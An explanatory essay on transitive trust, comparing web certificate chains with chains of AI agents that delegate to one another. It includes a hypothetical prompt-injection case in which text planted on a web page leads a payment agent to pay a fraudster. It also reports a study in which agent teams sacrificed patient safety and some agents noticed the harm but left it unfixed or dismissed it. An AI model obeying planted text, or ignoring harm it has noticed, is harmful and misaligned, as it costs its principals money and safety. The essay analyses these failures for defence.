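# Transitive trust and accountability when AI agents delegate to other AI agents

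## Certificate chains and chains of AI agents

Trust is transitive when one party accepts a stranger because someone it already trusts has vouched for that stranger. The web's certificate system depends on this kind of trust. A browser that opens a bank's website has no direct knowledge of the bank, and often none of the organisation that vouches for the bank, so it relies on another organisation further up the chain to vouch for the first. Engineers have run this system for about three decades, and many of its failures are publicly documented.

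AI agents have also begun to form chains. An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose its next action, such as a database query or a purchase, and then carries it out. An agent can also hand part of its task to another agent, along with some of the permission it received. This is called subdelegation, and the receiving agent is a subagent, which may subdelegate in turn. At the end of the chain, a shop or a bank has to decide whether to accept a request from unfamiliar software acting for a person it may never have dealt with. If the decision turns out badly, accountability depends on whether anyone can establish who did what and who authorised it, and call them to answer for it.

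### Keys, signatures and certificates

Public-key cryptography gives each party a pair of linked keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. An algorithm uses the private key and a message to compute a digital signature, a short piece of data that anyone with the public key can check. The check fails if even one character of the message changes, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a signature that passes. A valid signature therefore proves that the holder of a particular private key signed this exact message, but not who the holder is, because anybody can generate a pair of keys and claim it belongs to a bank.

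A certificate fills that gap. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), the internet standard for certificates, defines a certificate as a data structure that binds a public key to a subject, meaning a person or a system. A certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browsers and other software trust, asserts the binding by signing the certificate. The signed part holds the subject's name and public key, the CA's name, a serial number, and the dates between which the certificate is valid. For a website, the name that matters is the domain name. Anyone can check the signature and the dates, so a certificate can safely be sent over untrusted networks and kept in unsecured storage.

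The binding's reliability depends on what the CA did before signing. The standard lets a CA either test whether the applicant controls the private key or take the applicant's word for it, and the signature looks the same in both cases.

To check a CA's signature a browser needs the CA's own public key, and here the chain comes in. Software starts out with only a limited number of CA keys that it can rely on. The maker of the browser or operating system supplies these in a root store, the list of CAs that the software trusts directly. Most websites get their certificates from an intermediate CA, whose right to sign comes from another CA's certificate. The browser has to work its way from the site to something in the root store:

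1. The website sends its own certificate together with that of the intermediate CA.
2. The browser compares the name in the site's certificate with the address the user asked for, looks at the dates, and checks the signature with the intermediate CA's public key.
3. It checks the intermediate CA's certificate in much the same way, this time with the key of the CA above, and repeats the step if there are more intermediates.
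4. The climb ends at a CA whose key is in the root store. If it never gets there, the browser shows a warning.
5. While the connection is being set up, the website signs some fresh data. This proves that it holds the private key and has not merely copied somebody else's certificate.

In the third step, the browser must also confirm that the intermediate's certificate marks its holder as a CA. Without this check, any shop with an ordinary certificate could sign a certificate for a bank, and the signatures would all verify. Cooper and colleagues therefore distinguish CA certificates from "end entity" certificates, whose subjects have no authority to issue more. The original 1988 format had no field for this distinction, so software had to learn from elsewhere which keys belonged to CAs. The version that standards bodies completed in June 1996 added one, along with other optional fields, including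 a path-length limit on how many further CAs may follow.

### How an agent gets permission to act

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a working draft by people from OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Okta and other companies, describes an agent's operation as a loop. A user gives the agent program an instruction. The program sends it to a language model, along with descriptions of the available tools, which are outside services the program can call. The model's output selects a tool, the program calls it, and the result goes back to the model as new context. This repeats until the task is done. The instruction may also come from another agent instead of a user, and a tool may itself be another agent.

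An AI agent needs credentials for the services it calls. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) traces how an agent gets one under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. In its example, a user asks a desktop assistant to fetch a board presentation from the company's file store, which the assistant has never contacted before. The assistant's first request carries no credential, so the file store refuses it and points the assistant to a document that lists the authorization servers it accepts, which are services that issue permissions. The assistant identifies itself to one of these servers, the user logs in and consents, and the server issues a token, a digital credential that states what its holder may do.

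This token is good for one file store, for a limited range of actions (its scope) and for a short time. The assistant attaches it to every request. On each call, the file store must check that an authorization server it trusts issued the token, that the token names this file store as its destination, and that its scope covers the action. If the file store needs to call another service, it may not forward the assistant's token and must get its own credential.

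Handing a task to another agent takes a different protocol, because a remote agent is more than a function with inputs and outputs. In Agent2Agent (A2A), the leading standard for this, an agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its abilities, its address and how to log in. Another agent reads the card, sends a task, and gets back progress reports and a result. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, explains that A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, so the caller can't see its tools, memory, model or plan.

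The subagent will often need its own permission, which token exchange can supply. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies this method for OAuth, the family of standards behind most delegated access on the web. A program sends the authorization server a token that represents the user and, optionally, a second token that represents the party that will act. If its policy allows the request, the server issues a new token suited to the next service. The new token can grant less access than the original.

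A2A itself provides only part of this. AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, reports in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) that the March 2026 version lets an agent pause mid-task to ask for authorisation. The request can pass up the chain of agents until it reaches a person who can decide. But the protocol deliberately does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to cancel it, so each company has to settle those points itself or with its partners.

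### Who is asking, and on whose authority

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorisation determines whether that party may do what it asks. A browser authenticates a website when it checks the site's certificate chain. A file store makes an authorisation decision when it checks the scope of a token.

Identifying an agent and confirming its authority are separate checks, and either can succeed without the other. Flanagan (2026) observes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software sent a request tells a service very little about whether to allow it. A service can also sometimes confirm that an agent has authority for an action without learning the name of the person who granted it. With agents, the main danger is treating proof of identity as proof of authority. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) add in *Authorization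 Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a language model's choice to call a tool is only a proposal, and another part of the system still has to decide whether the call is permissible.

When software acts for a person, the token can represent the relationship in two ways. Under impersonation, the agent uses the user's credential, or a token that identifies only the user, so the receiving service cannot distinguish the agent from the user. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token names both the user, whose rights are being exercised, and the agent exercising them. Jones and colleagues provide an "act" (actor) field to identify the agent. If one agent has passed work to another, this field can contain a further "act" field, with the current agent outermost and the earliest most deeply nested. The nested fields form an actor chain that records which agents acted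 for whom, although under the standard only the current actor in the chain counts in the access decision.

Practice has lagged behind. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, reported that agents often impersonate their users. Services then log an agent's actions as the user's own, so nobody can later tell the two apart. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) noted that, as of April 2026, the standards still had no consistent way to represent an acting agent across different types of token, and proposed one.

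Laziness is not the only reason to let an agent use the user's own token. Schifter (2026), in *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, describes a multi-agent assistant at the data company Eon in which a remote agent reads the data catalogue with the calling user's token. It does so because staff in different teams may see different data, and even the definition of "active customer" can vary between teams. An agent using a general service account would ignore these differences. A2A has no dedicated place for the user's identity, so Eon's engineers had to put it in a field meant for labelling conversations. Schifter says this works because Eon runs both ends. If two companies don't share such a convention, the user's identity may not get from one company's agent to the other's.

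### A name and a power

The main difference between the two chains is that a website's certificate establishes identity, while an agent's token grants power to act. The certificate lets a site prove that it is the site at a given address, but does not show whether its owner is honest or solvent. Jones and colleagues define an access token as representing "a delegated authorization decision", and Dissanayaka describes it as the owner's authority on loan. A browser that accepts a false certificate connects its user to an impostor, and the harm comes from what the user does next, such as typing in a password. When a bank accepts a payment token that an agent is misusing, the money leaves the account immediately.

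CA certificates blur this contrast and are the reason the comparison is worth making. An intermediate CA, like a subagent, receives a power from somebody above it, in this case the power to issue certificates that others will believe. But that power is narrow, and software can check most of its bounds mechanically. Agents receive tasks in ordinary language. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "summarize and send the report". This request states a goal but doesn't specify which report to send, who may receive it, or when the permission ends, so the model fills in these details as it goes.

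The two kinds of chain also start in different places. Certificate trust starts on the side of the relying party, the one who must decide whether to accept a certificate, because the browser's maker picks the CAs in the root store. Authority in an agent chain starts with the principal, the person or organisation for whom the first agent acts and whose money or data is at stake. An intermediate CA also typically operates for years under one certificate, whereas an agent may pick its subagent mid-task, based on an agent card it has just read.

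### Agents already hand work across company lines

Such handovers are in commercial use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its phone operating system, and the agents inside other developers' apps, so Celia can pass a long-running task to an app's agent. Tencent is also using A2A to connect WeChat to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers, so that a user can start a message or a call through the assistant, with authorisation on both sides. Google and PayPal are extending A2A to shopping, where a buyer's agent deals with a merchant's agent and a companion protocol handles payment authorisation.

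The foundation promotes the protocol, so its account is not a neutral survey. The often-quoted figure of more than 150 supporting organisations, up from about 50 in April 2025, measures backing, not traffic. Schifter's report from Eon is stronger evidence because much of it describes what went wrong. Eon adopted A2A partly because customers wanted to plug in agents that their own teams had built, on frameworks Eon does not run and with source code it will never see. Eon could not have built private integrations for those agents in advance. Most of these examples involve a single handover between two companies. A subagent can extend the chain to a third agent without new technology by delegating to it as its own caller did.

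### A purchase through three agents

Suppose a small firm lets agent A buy machine parts for up to $5,000 until Friday. Agent A finds agent B, a parts-sourcing specialist run by another company, and lets it order for up to $3,000 until Wednesday. Agent B does not handle payments, so it passes that step to agent C with the same limits. The firm is the principal, B and C are subagents, and each delegation is one hop.

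| Hop | From | To | Spending limit | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The firm | Agent A | $5,000 | Friday |
| 2 | Agent A | Agent B | $3,000 | Wednesday |
| 3 | Agent B | Agent C | $3,000 | Wednesday |

While looking up the supplier's payment details, C reads a web page where a fraudster has planted text written to steer any agent that reads it. C then pays $2,800 to a fraudulent supplier.

Every credential in the chain was valid. Nobody forged a signature or stole a key or token, and the $2,800 payment came in before Wednesday and under the $3,000 limit. A payment service that checked all of this would have found no reason to reject the payment. Even the fraudster's website could have had a valid certificate, since the certificate would only have confirmed the site's address. The firm wanted parts from a real supplier, but that requirement wasn't in any field the payment service could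 check.

Whether the chain worked depends on what it was supposed to carry, and it might carry at least four things. Two of them reached C intact. The first is assurance of identity, since B's operator can vouch that C is the agent it appears to be, as a CA vouches for a website. The second is permission, in this case to spend up to $3,000 until Wednesday.

Duty is harder to trace. If B had a duty to make sure the supplier was genuine, that duty may have moved to C with the payment, stayed with B, or ended up with both. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that delegating does more than split a task into pieces, because it also assigns responsibility and so brings in accountability for the outcome. They warn that as chains grow longer each agent may behave as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". Agent B, which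 passed on its limits unchanged, could be an example.

Another question is who is liable, meaning who has the legal duty to bear or compensate the loss. Flanagan asks who is responsible when a software travel agent exceeds its user's budget. That agent breached a clear limit, whereas all three agents here stayed within theirs. Technical standards offer little help. Even for certificates, Cooper and colleagues expressly decline to prescribe "legally binding rules or duties" and leave users to consult the CA's published policy before relying on one. The answer has to come from contracts and the general law, and the firm, the company behind B, whoever runs C and the payment service can each argue that someone else should repay the $2,800.

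## What kind of trust passes along a chain

In the three-agent purchase, the firm chose agent A, A chose B, and B chose C, which paid a fraudster. The firm can object that it never trusted C. B's operator might reply that the firm trusted A, A trusted B and B trusted C, so the firm also trusted C. Whether this reply works depends on what "trusted" means, because the word covers several attitudes and not all of them are transitive.

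### Statements, performance and judgement

One kind of trust is belief that a statement is true. A browser that accepts a certificate relies on the CA's statement that a particular key belongs to a particular domain. A second kind is confidence in performance, such as the firm's expectation that A will find suitable parts at a fair price. A third is confidence in judgement, the expectation that someone will choose well when delegating a job. Confidence in performance gives little support to confidence in judgement, because a good buyer of machine parts may be a poor judge of payment agents.

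Accepting what someone says takes confidence in both their honesty (they believe what they say) and their competence (what they believe is true). Harbison (1997), in *Trusting in Computer Systems*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis, describes an honest financial officer who drinks, so figures produced after a long lunch often need correcting. The employer is sure that the officer believes the figures, but doesn't share that belief. For software, "believes" can mean that a program has permission to act as if something were true.

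### The argument, premise by premise

The everyday argument has two premises: A trusts B, and B trusts C. It concludes that A may trust C. Suppose both premises concern performance, so that A trusts B to pay suppliers correctly and B trusts C to do the same. The conclusion doesn't follow, because A's confidence was in B's own work, and B might pay suppliers flawlessly while being careless about who else does it. A version that does work needs more:

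1. A has confidence in B's judgement about who can do this job.
2. B tells A, honestly, that C can do it.
3. C will work for A as well as it has worked for B.
4. Therefore A has good reason to trust C with the job.

The third premise is easy to overlook. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, gives the example of Bob, who trusts Carol to service his car and recommends her garage to Alice. Bob is honest and his trust in Carol is justified. But Carol has been giving him excellent service because she would like to go out with him, and Alice gets a worse deal. In the same way, C may have a spotless record with B only because B has always asked it to make simple payments to well-known suppliers.

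The conditions for trust become harder to meet with each further hop. If C wants to delegate the payment to another agent, D, B's good opinion of how C handles payments is no longer enough. A also needs B to be a good judge of whether C chooses other agents well, and B may have seen C make hundreds of payments without ever seeing it choose a subagent.

Certificate chains also depend on judgement at every step above the last one. A CA that certifies an intermediate CA is vouching for an organisation that will vouch for others. Christianson describes a tree of CAs where each user starts from a local CA and needs the key of somebody in a different branch. The user must assume that the local CA is right to trust the CA at the top, and that the top CA is right to trust the one in the other branch. Since a user may need a key from any branch, every user ends up trusting the whole tree, which Christianson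 calls "hopelessly risky". On the web, a CA's narrow power limits the damage somewhat, but B's choice of C was a much broader judgement.

### Trust without consent

Some systems pass trust along automatically, without requiring these premises. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, call this "unintensional transitivity". B can in effect add to the list of things A trusts without A's explicit consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge. They argue that designers need not accept it, and that the usual proofs of it depend on unpalatable logical assumptions.

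Christianson's later paper reconstructs one such proof to show where it fails. It defines trust as a rule of inference, under which A trusts B about X if A believes X whenever A believes that B says X. Now suppose that C says X to A, and A knows that B trusts C about X. A reasons that if B had heard C, B would believe X. A is also confident in B's competence, so A concludes that X is true. The proof never uses B's honesty, so A would reach the same conclusion even if B were a habitual liar.

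A counterexample shows the error. Carol holds the backup key to Bob's online presence and is about to lose power while Bob is offline. She asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain string of digits. Bob knows this message means Carol has destroyed the key, but Alice takes it literally and forms a false belief. Bob's trust in Carol was justified, and Bob told Alice nothing. The proof failed because it treated what C says to A as if C had said it to B. Christianson's fix is to require B to assert X to A directly.

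This matters for agents because they often forward each other's output. C might report "supplier verified" to B, which by their convention means only that the account number has a valid format. If B passes the message up unchanged, A may read it as confirmation that the supplier is genuine. A at least has B's own assurance if B has to make the claim itself.

Columbia University's undated lecture slide *Transitive Trust* gives the opposite rule, that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C, often without knowing it. The disagreement is largely about words, because Harbison would call this relation reliance, which he accepts is transitive. If A relies on B for something and B relies on C for it, then A relies on C, whether or not A has agreed to this or even heard of C. The firm relied on C, since C's mistake cost it $2,800.

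Relying on someone else's work need not be dangerous if you can check it. Christianson's example is a security certificate that only Bob may issue, based on tests that Carol runs. The tests are public, so if Alice has the skill, she can repeat them and find out whether Bob acted correctly without trusting either of them. The firm had no comparable way to check the supplier before C paid.

### Authority does pass along

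Permission behaves differently from confidence. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) presents a logic that shows how. It defines a relation called "speaks for". X speaks for Y, written X ⇒ Y, if others may treat anything X says as though Y had said it. The relation is transitive, so if X ⇒ Y and Y ⇒ Z, then X ⇒ Z. Under the "handoff" axiom, if Y says that X speaks for Y, then X does speak for Y.

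Applied to the purchase, with each "says" backed by a signature that the payment service can check, the logic gives this derivation:

| Step | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The firm says (A ⇒ the firm) | Given |
| 2 | A says (B ⇒ A) | Given |
| 3 | B says (C ⇒ B) | Given |
| 4 | C says "pay $2,800" | Given |
| 5 | A ⇒ the firm | Handoff, from 1 |
| 6 | B ⇒ A | Handoff, from 2 |
| 7 | C ⇒ B | Handoff, from 3 |
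| 8 | C ⇒ the firm | Transitivity, from 5, 6 and 7 |
| 9 | The firm says "pay $2,800" | From 4 and 8 |

The payment service may therefore treat the order as the firm's own. The derivation establishes only who gave the order, not whether the payment is wise or the supplier exists.

The handoff axiom works because the owner of an authority can confer it by declaration, so B can make C its representative by saying so. Christianson similarly distinguishes trusting Bob from believing that Bob has jurisdiction. If Bob is in charge of allocating keys, his announcement that Alice's key is K makes K her key. Competence has no such axiom, because B cannot make C careful by declaring that C is careful.

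The derivation is also uncomfortable because C ends up speaking for the firm, which named only A. Christianson and Harbison warned about something close to this, but here the firm did consent to something. By letting A speak for it without restriction, it gave A the power to appoint others.

Lampson and colleagues saw that the axiom allowed too much. They adopted it for simplicity but preferred to assume only some instances of it. For example, if every member of a group speaks for the group, any member could use the handoff to let an outsider speak for the group too. Lampson and colleagues also suggest a qualified form of "speaks for" that covers only certain statements, such as requests to read one file. The firm would want A to speak for it only on purchases of machine parts up to $5,000, and each later handoff would have to stay within those limits.

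### Names for investigators, permissions for machines

If authority is what passes well along a chain, then a relying party deciding on a request would rather see proof of authority than proof of identity. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1999) presents an alternative to the standard certificate based on this view. The paper, which describes the Simple Public Key Infrastructure (SPKI), argues that certificates inherited their emphasis on names from a time when people met in person. A name was useful then because it reminded people of what they already knew about its owner. On the internet, the holder of a key is often a complete stranger, so the name brings nothing to mind.

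On their account, a program needs to know whether the holder of a key may do a particular thing, and it can almost never learn this from the holder's name. Relying on the name can also weaken security. Suppose one certificate grants a payment permission to "Acme Payments" and another binds the name "Acme Payments" to a key. The two probably come from different issuers, one an authority on permissions and the other on names, and an attacker who corrupts either can obtain the permission. Putting both facts in a single certificate removes one issuer, but the remaining issuer must be an authority on both.

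An SPKI certificate ties a permission directly to a key. Somebody can record whose key it is, for logs or for punishment after wrongdoing, but this record is not used to grant access. It has to be good enough to "satisfy lawyers or private investigators", and an attacker gains no permission by falsifying it. The record does not need to be online, since people would consult it only in unusual cases.

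For agents the argument against names is, if anything, stronger, since an agent's name may be new to everyone who sees it. But the SPKI view does not suit every case. A person who types a bank's address wants to reach that particular bank, so the browser should check the name. Names can matter before a transaction as well as after it. Christianson notes that Alice may trust Bob without thinking him trustworthy, for instance because her insurer will cover the loss if he misbehaves. Similarly, a payment service could accept C's request because it knows which company runs C and that the company can pay for mistakes. The service would then be relying partly on the link from key to name, and a forged link could cost it money even if every permission were genuine.

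### What a 98% reliable hop adds up to

Now suppose that every agent in a chain has valid authority and that each hop does its part correctly 98% of the time. If failures are independent, the chance that all *n* hops work is 0.98^*n*, which is about 90% for five hops and 82% for ten. For a ten-hop chain to work 98% of the time, each hop would have to be about 99.8% reliable.

Independence is a strong assumption. Agents that run on the same language model share its training and therefore many of its weaknesses, so an instruction that one copy misreads is likely to trip up another. Without independence, the average of 98% only fixes a range for the whole chain:

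| Hops | Failures never coincide | Failures are independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 90.4% | 98% |
| 10 | 80% | 81.7% | 98% |

A plain chain is more likely to succeed when its agents share the same weaknesses. If every agent fails on the same few tasks, the failures are concentrated there and more of the other tasks pass through the whole chain without a failure. The Columbia slide's rule that a trust graph is as secure as its weakest link corresponds to the right-hand column, which is the best case.

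Shared weaknesses do harm when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose 2% of C's payments are bad and a checking agent misses 2% of bad payments. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the causes of C's mistakes, one payment in 2,500 is bad and gets past both agents. If the checker runs on the same model and is always misled by whatever misled C, one in 50 gets through, the same as with no checker. A fraudster makes this worse by deliberately looking for inputs that cause failures. Text that fools one copy of a model can be sent to every agent that runs on it, and the average failure rate in ordinary use then predicts very little.

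The arithmetic also assumes that an agent which is 98% reliable when tested alone stays 98% reliable as part of a chain.

### Whether agents in a group stop checking

Tomašev and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference" from the study of human organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. They argue that for a current AI model, the zone covers nearly everything that doesn't trigger a safety filter or break its system instructions. A slight misunderstanding at the top of a chain can then travel all the way down, which is why they warn about unthinking routers. They propose building agents that notice when a permissible request is ambiguous in context, then challenge the sender or ask a human. They offer no data for the claim about long chains.

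*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) has since provided some evidence on the mechanism by comparing single agents with teams on tasks where safety conflicts with cost. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers told them to catch at least 95% of cases while spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both goals was impossible on the data provided, so the agents had to choose which one to sacrifice. Either one agent did all the work, or a project-manager agent split it among eight coding agents that had no direct contact with each other. The researchers ran each setup about 30 times on each of five Anthropic models, with every agent in a team using the same model.

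Teams gave up more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the two weaker models. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, though. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

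To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. The model had to quote evidence from the transcript for each behaviour it recorded. With Mythos Preview, teams did less of all three than single agents. Some agents noticed the harm but left it for another agent to fix, or argued that it didn't matter. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but the gap fell to 4 points after controlling for the three behaviours. The behaviours therefore account for about 84% of the gap, although this result is correlational because the researchers didn't assign them at random. On the recommender task, they accounted for only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

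Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. On the sepsis task, it did help to name one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and the power to change any file. This raised the average score by 26 points over the ordinary team, slightly more than the single agent's advantage. Adding a written safety specification from the project manager increased the gain to 32 points. On the recommender task, a safety lead alone made almost no difference, but the combination closed about two-thirds of the gap.

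These findings support part of Tomašev and colleagues' claim. Agents let through problems that the same model would have been more likely to catch working alone. But the coding teams were only one hop deep, so the study can't show whether the effect grows with the length of the chain. It also tested only one company's models, and two of its four authors work for that company. Srinivasan and colleagues add that it can be sensible for agents to stay within their assigned part, since taking initiative beyond it can also cause harm. Their results suggest that a general instruction to be vigilant helps less than giving one agent both the duty to check and the authority to act.

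That is easier to arrange in a shared workspace than across three companies. The safety lead could open and edit everything the other coders wrote, whereas agent A cannot see inside B and may not know that C exists. The firm could get some of the same effect by making A responsible for confirming the supplier and requiring A's approval before any payment. B and C would then have to send the supplier's details back up the chain, and C would need a permission that works only after A approves them.

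## Limits on the length of a chain

In the parts purchase, agent A dealt with agent B and may have had no information about C. The firm could have tried to prevent this by forbidding B to subdelegate or by capping the number of hops. Digital certificates have supported both controls since 1996, and several well-documented failures occurred when a certificate authority left one out or a browser didn't check it.

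### A flag and a counter

Both controls are in a part of the certificate called basic constraints. One is a yes/no flag that marks the holder as a CA. If the flag is missing or set to no, Cooper and colleagues forbid software to use the certificate's key to check the signatures on other certificates. The other is the path-length limit, a number in the pathLenConstraint field that caps how many intermediate CA certificates may follow this one in a chain. The last certificate, usually the website's, doesn't count. A CA with a limit of zero can therefore sign certificates for websites, but any CA it creates beneath itself will not work.

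A CA that forgets to include the flag is safe because the holder gets no power to sign, but one that forgets to include the number is exposed because the chain can grow to any length.

To apply the limit, a browser keeps a running count of how many more CAs it will accept. The count starts at the number of certificates in the chain, leaving out the root, so it can't run out unless some certificate lowers it. The browser then works down from the root, and for each intermediate CA it does the following:

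1. It confirms that the CA flag is set to yes.
2. It confirms that the count is above zero, then subtracts one.
3. If this certificate has a path-length limit lower than the count, it reduces the count to that limit.

Suppose an intermediate CA, I, has a limit of zero. In one chain, I signs a shop's certificate directly. In another, I certifies a further CA, J, which signs the shop's certificate.

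| Stage | I signs for the shop | I certifies J, which signs for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Starting count | 2 | 3 |
| After checking I | 1, reduced to 0 by I's limit | 2, reduced to 0 by I's limit |
| At J | J is not in this chain | The count is 0, so the browser rejects the chain |
| At the shop | The browser accepts the chain | The browser never gets this far |

In the rejected chain, every signature is valid and J's flag is set to yes. Without the limit in I's certificate, the count would have gone from 3 to 2 to 1 and the browser would have accepted the shop. J can't get around I's limit by writing a high limit into its own certificate, because the third step can only lower the count.

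Certificates that a CA issues to itself, for instance when it changes keys, don't count toward the limit. Software may also ignore a limit written in a root's own certificate, because the standard treats the root as the starting point of the chain and not as part of it. A CA that wants a limit to hold everywhere has to put it in its intermediate certificates.

### TurkTrust's two accidental CAs

In August 2011 the Turkish certificate authority (CA) TurkTrust turned two of its customers into CAs by mistake. *A few technical details about the case by TURKTRUST* (Ozarar, 2013) gives the company's account, as sent to the CA/Browser Forum. TurkTrust's test system contained two certificate templates with the CA flag set, and somebody copied the test templates onto the live system. On 8 August the live system used them for two orders. Two days later another order failed because a correct template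 was missing, so staff replaced the whole set. This fixed the fault, but nobody noticed the two bad certificates, and TurkTrust passed an outside audit that November.

The customers were a Turkish government body and a bank, according to CITP's *Turktrust Certificate Authority Errors Demonstrate The Risk of "Subordinate" Certificates*, an article from a Princeton University research centre. Both had expected ordinary website certificates. One asked TurkTrust to revoke its certificate before using it. The other ran a webmail server with its certificate for over a year, apparently unaware that it could sign for any site on the web. On 6 December 2012 an administrator moved the certificate and its key to a firewall that was set up to read encrypted traffic. Such a firewall poses as each site that a user visits, and this one seems to have started signing certificates automatically once it had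 a CA's key. It produced one for Google's domains the same day. (A firewall would misuse an intermediate certified by the Chinese CA CNNIC in a similar way in 2015.)

Chrome detected the false certificate, blocked the connection and reported it to Google, which alerted TurkTrust on 26 December. Amann searched a research archive of certificates that users at monitored sites had encountered and found neither of the two intermediate certificates (*Searching the ICSI Notary for Rogue Turktrust Intermediate Certificates*). This supports TurkTrust's claim that the interception was local rather than a widespread attack, though an archive of selected sites can't rule out use elsewhere.

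Gervase Markham of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, asked on the Forum's mailing list whether a path-length limit would have helped. Sleevi (2013), an engineer at Google, replied that it depended on which certificate carried the limit. The chain ran from TurkTrust's root to its intermediate, then to the customer's accidental CA certificate, and then to the false Google certificate. A limit of zero on TurkTrust's intermediate would have made browsers reject the chain, because another CA certificate followed it. The same limit on the customer's certificate would have done nothing, because the false Google certificate was issued directly from it. The exchange implies that TurkTrust's intermediate had no limit. Amann writes that the root itself signed the two certificates, which would mean there was no intermediate to limit, but Sleevi lists each certificate in the chain, including an intermediate.

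So the limit has to be higher in the chain than the mistake. This worked in South Korea, where a government CA had issued schools, libraries and museums more than a thousand certificates with the CA flag set. Because of a path-length limit further up the chain, a properly written browser would reject anything signed with those certificates.

TurkTrust's intermediate lacked a path-length limit, although the control was easy to add. Palmer (2013), also at Google, reported in the thread that Chrome already enforced such limits where it found them. Sleevi said CAs had a financial reason to omit them, because a CA that limits a new intermediate gives up abilities that its competitors keep, such as creating a CA for a corporate customer. Fixing old intermediates was harder still. Sleevi explained the next day that if a CA issues a new, limited certificate for the same key but leaves the old one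 valid, the limit achieves nothing because the old one still works. If the CA revokes the old one, some software will build its chain through the revoked certificate and reject legitimate sites. Switching to a new key and revoking the old certificate means reissuing every website certificate underneath. Sleevi doubted that recommending limits would do "much more than make us feel good" unless the Forum or the browser makers made them compulsory. Palmer said that Google would be happy to require them if the community agreed.

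This kind of change should be easier for agents. A token for one purchase lasts days at most, so if a service began issuing limited tokens today, its unlimited ones would soon expire. The commercial incentive may well be the same, though, because a company that rents out agents would rather offer one that can bring in any specialist it needs.

### A forged CA

TurkTrust's mistake was innocent, but Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008) set out to make a CA on purpose. *MD5 considered harmful today* describes how they exploited the way CAs sign certificates. A CA's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the certificate's text, and signs the hash instead of the text. If two certificates have the same hash, a signature on one is also valid on the other. Cryptographers had known since 2004 how to produce such pairs for a hash function called MD5, yet six CAs that browsers trusted were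 still using it.

The team prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash: an ordinary website certificate with the CA flag set to no, and an intermediate CA certificate with the flag set to yes. To make the hashes match, they had to predict exactly what the CA would write in the website certificate, including its serial number and the second at which its validity began. They could do this at RapidSSL, which numbered its certificates in sequence and issued each one exactly six seconds after the customer's last click. The calculation took about 18 hours on a cluster of 200 PlayStation 3 consoles, then several hours on an ordinary computer. On the fourth weekend of trying, the team got the serial number and timing right and copied RapidSSL's signature onto the CA certificate. They had spent $657 on certificates. All common browsers would have accepted any website certificate signed by the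 forged CA, but the team had deliberately dated the CA certificate to August 2004 so that it would already have expired.

RapidSSL's root had no path-length limit. Sotirov and colleagues note that with a limit of zero, software that checks the limit would have rejected everything the forged CA signed. But the standard lets software ignore a limit set on a root, so the protection would have varied between programs.

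An attacker could also have avoided the limit entirely by forging a website certificate instead of a CA certificate. Sotirov and colleagues point out that the same method works for both. The chain is then no longer than a genuine one, so it stays within the limit. The limit would still have reduced the damage, because each forgery would have covered only the site names written into it, and the attacker would have had to repeat the whole procedure for other targets. But that would hardly have hindered someone who wanted to impersonate one large bank, so CAs needed to stop using MD5.

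### Software that skipped the check

A limit also depends on the relying party's software to enforce it. Benham (2002), in *IE SSL Vulnerability*, reported that Microsoft's Internet Explorer, then the most widely used browser, did not check basic constraints, which specify whether a certificate's holder may sign other certificates at all. Anybody with a valid certificate for any domain could use it to sign a certificate for any other, and Internet Explorer showed no warning. In Benham's example, the administrator of a small website signs a certificate for Amazon.

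Versions 5 and 5.5 accepted such chains outright. Version 6 rejected them if the middle certificate explicitly set the CA flag to no and marked the field containing it as critical, meaning that software must not ignore it. When the field was absent, version 6 treated the holder as a CA, which is the reverse of the standard's default. VeriSign, a major CA, usually left the field out, so an attacker only had to buy a certificate from VeriSign. Netscape 4 and Mozilla handled these chains correctly. Microsoft confirmed that the Windows functions for validating certificate chains did not check the field, which exposed other programs that relied on those functions. It also confirmed that several of its Macintosh products had the same flaw.

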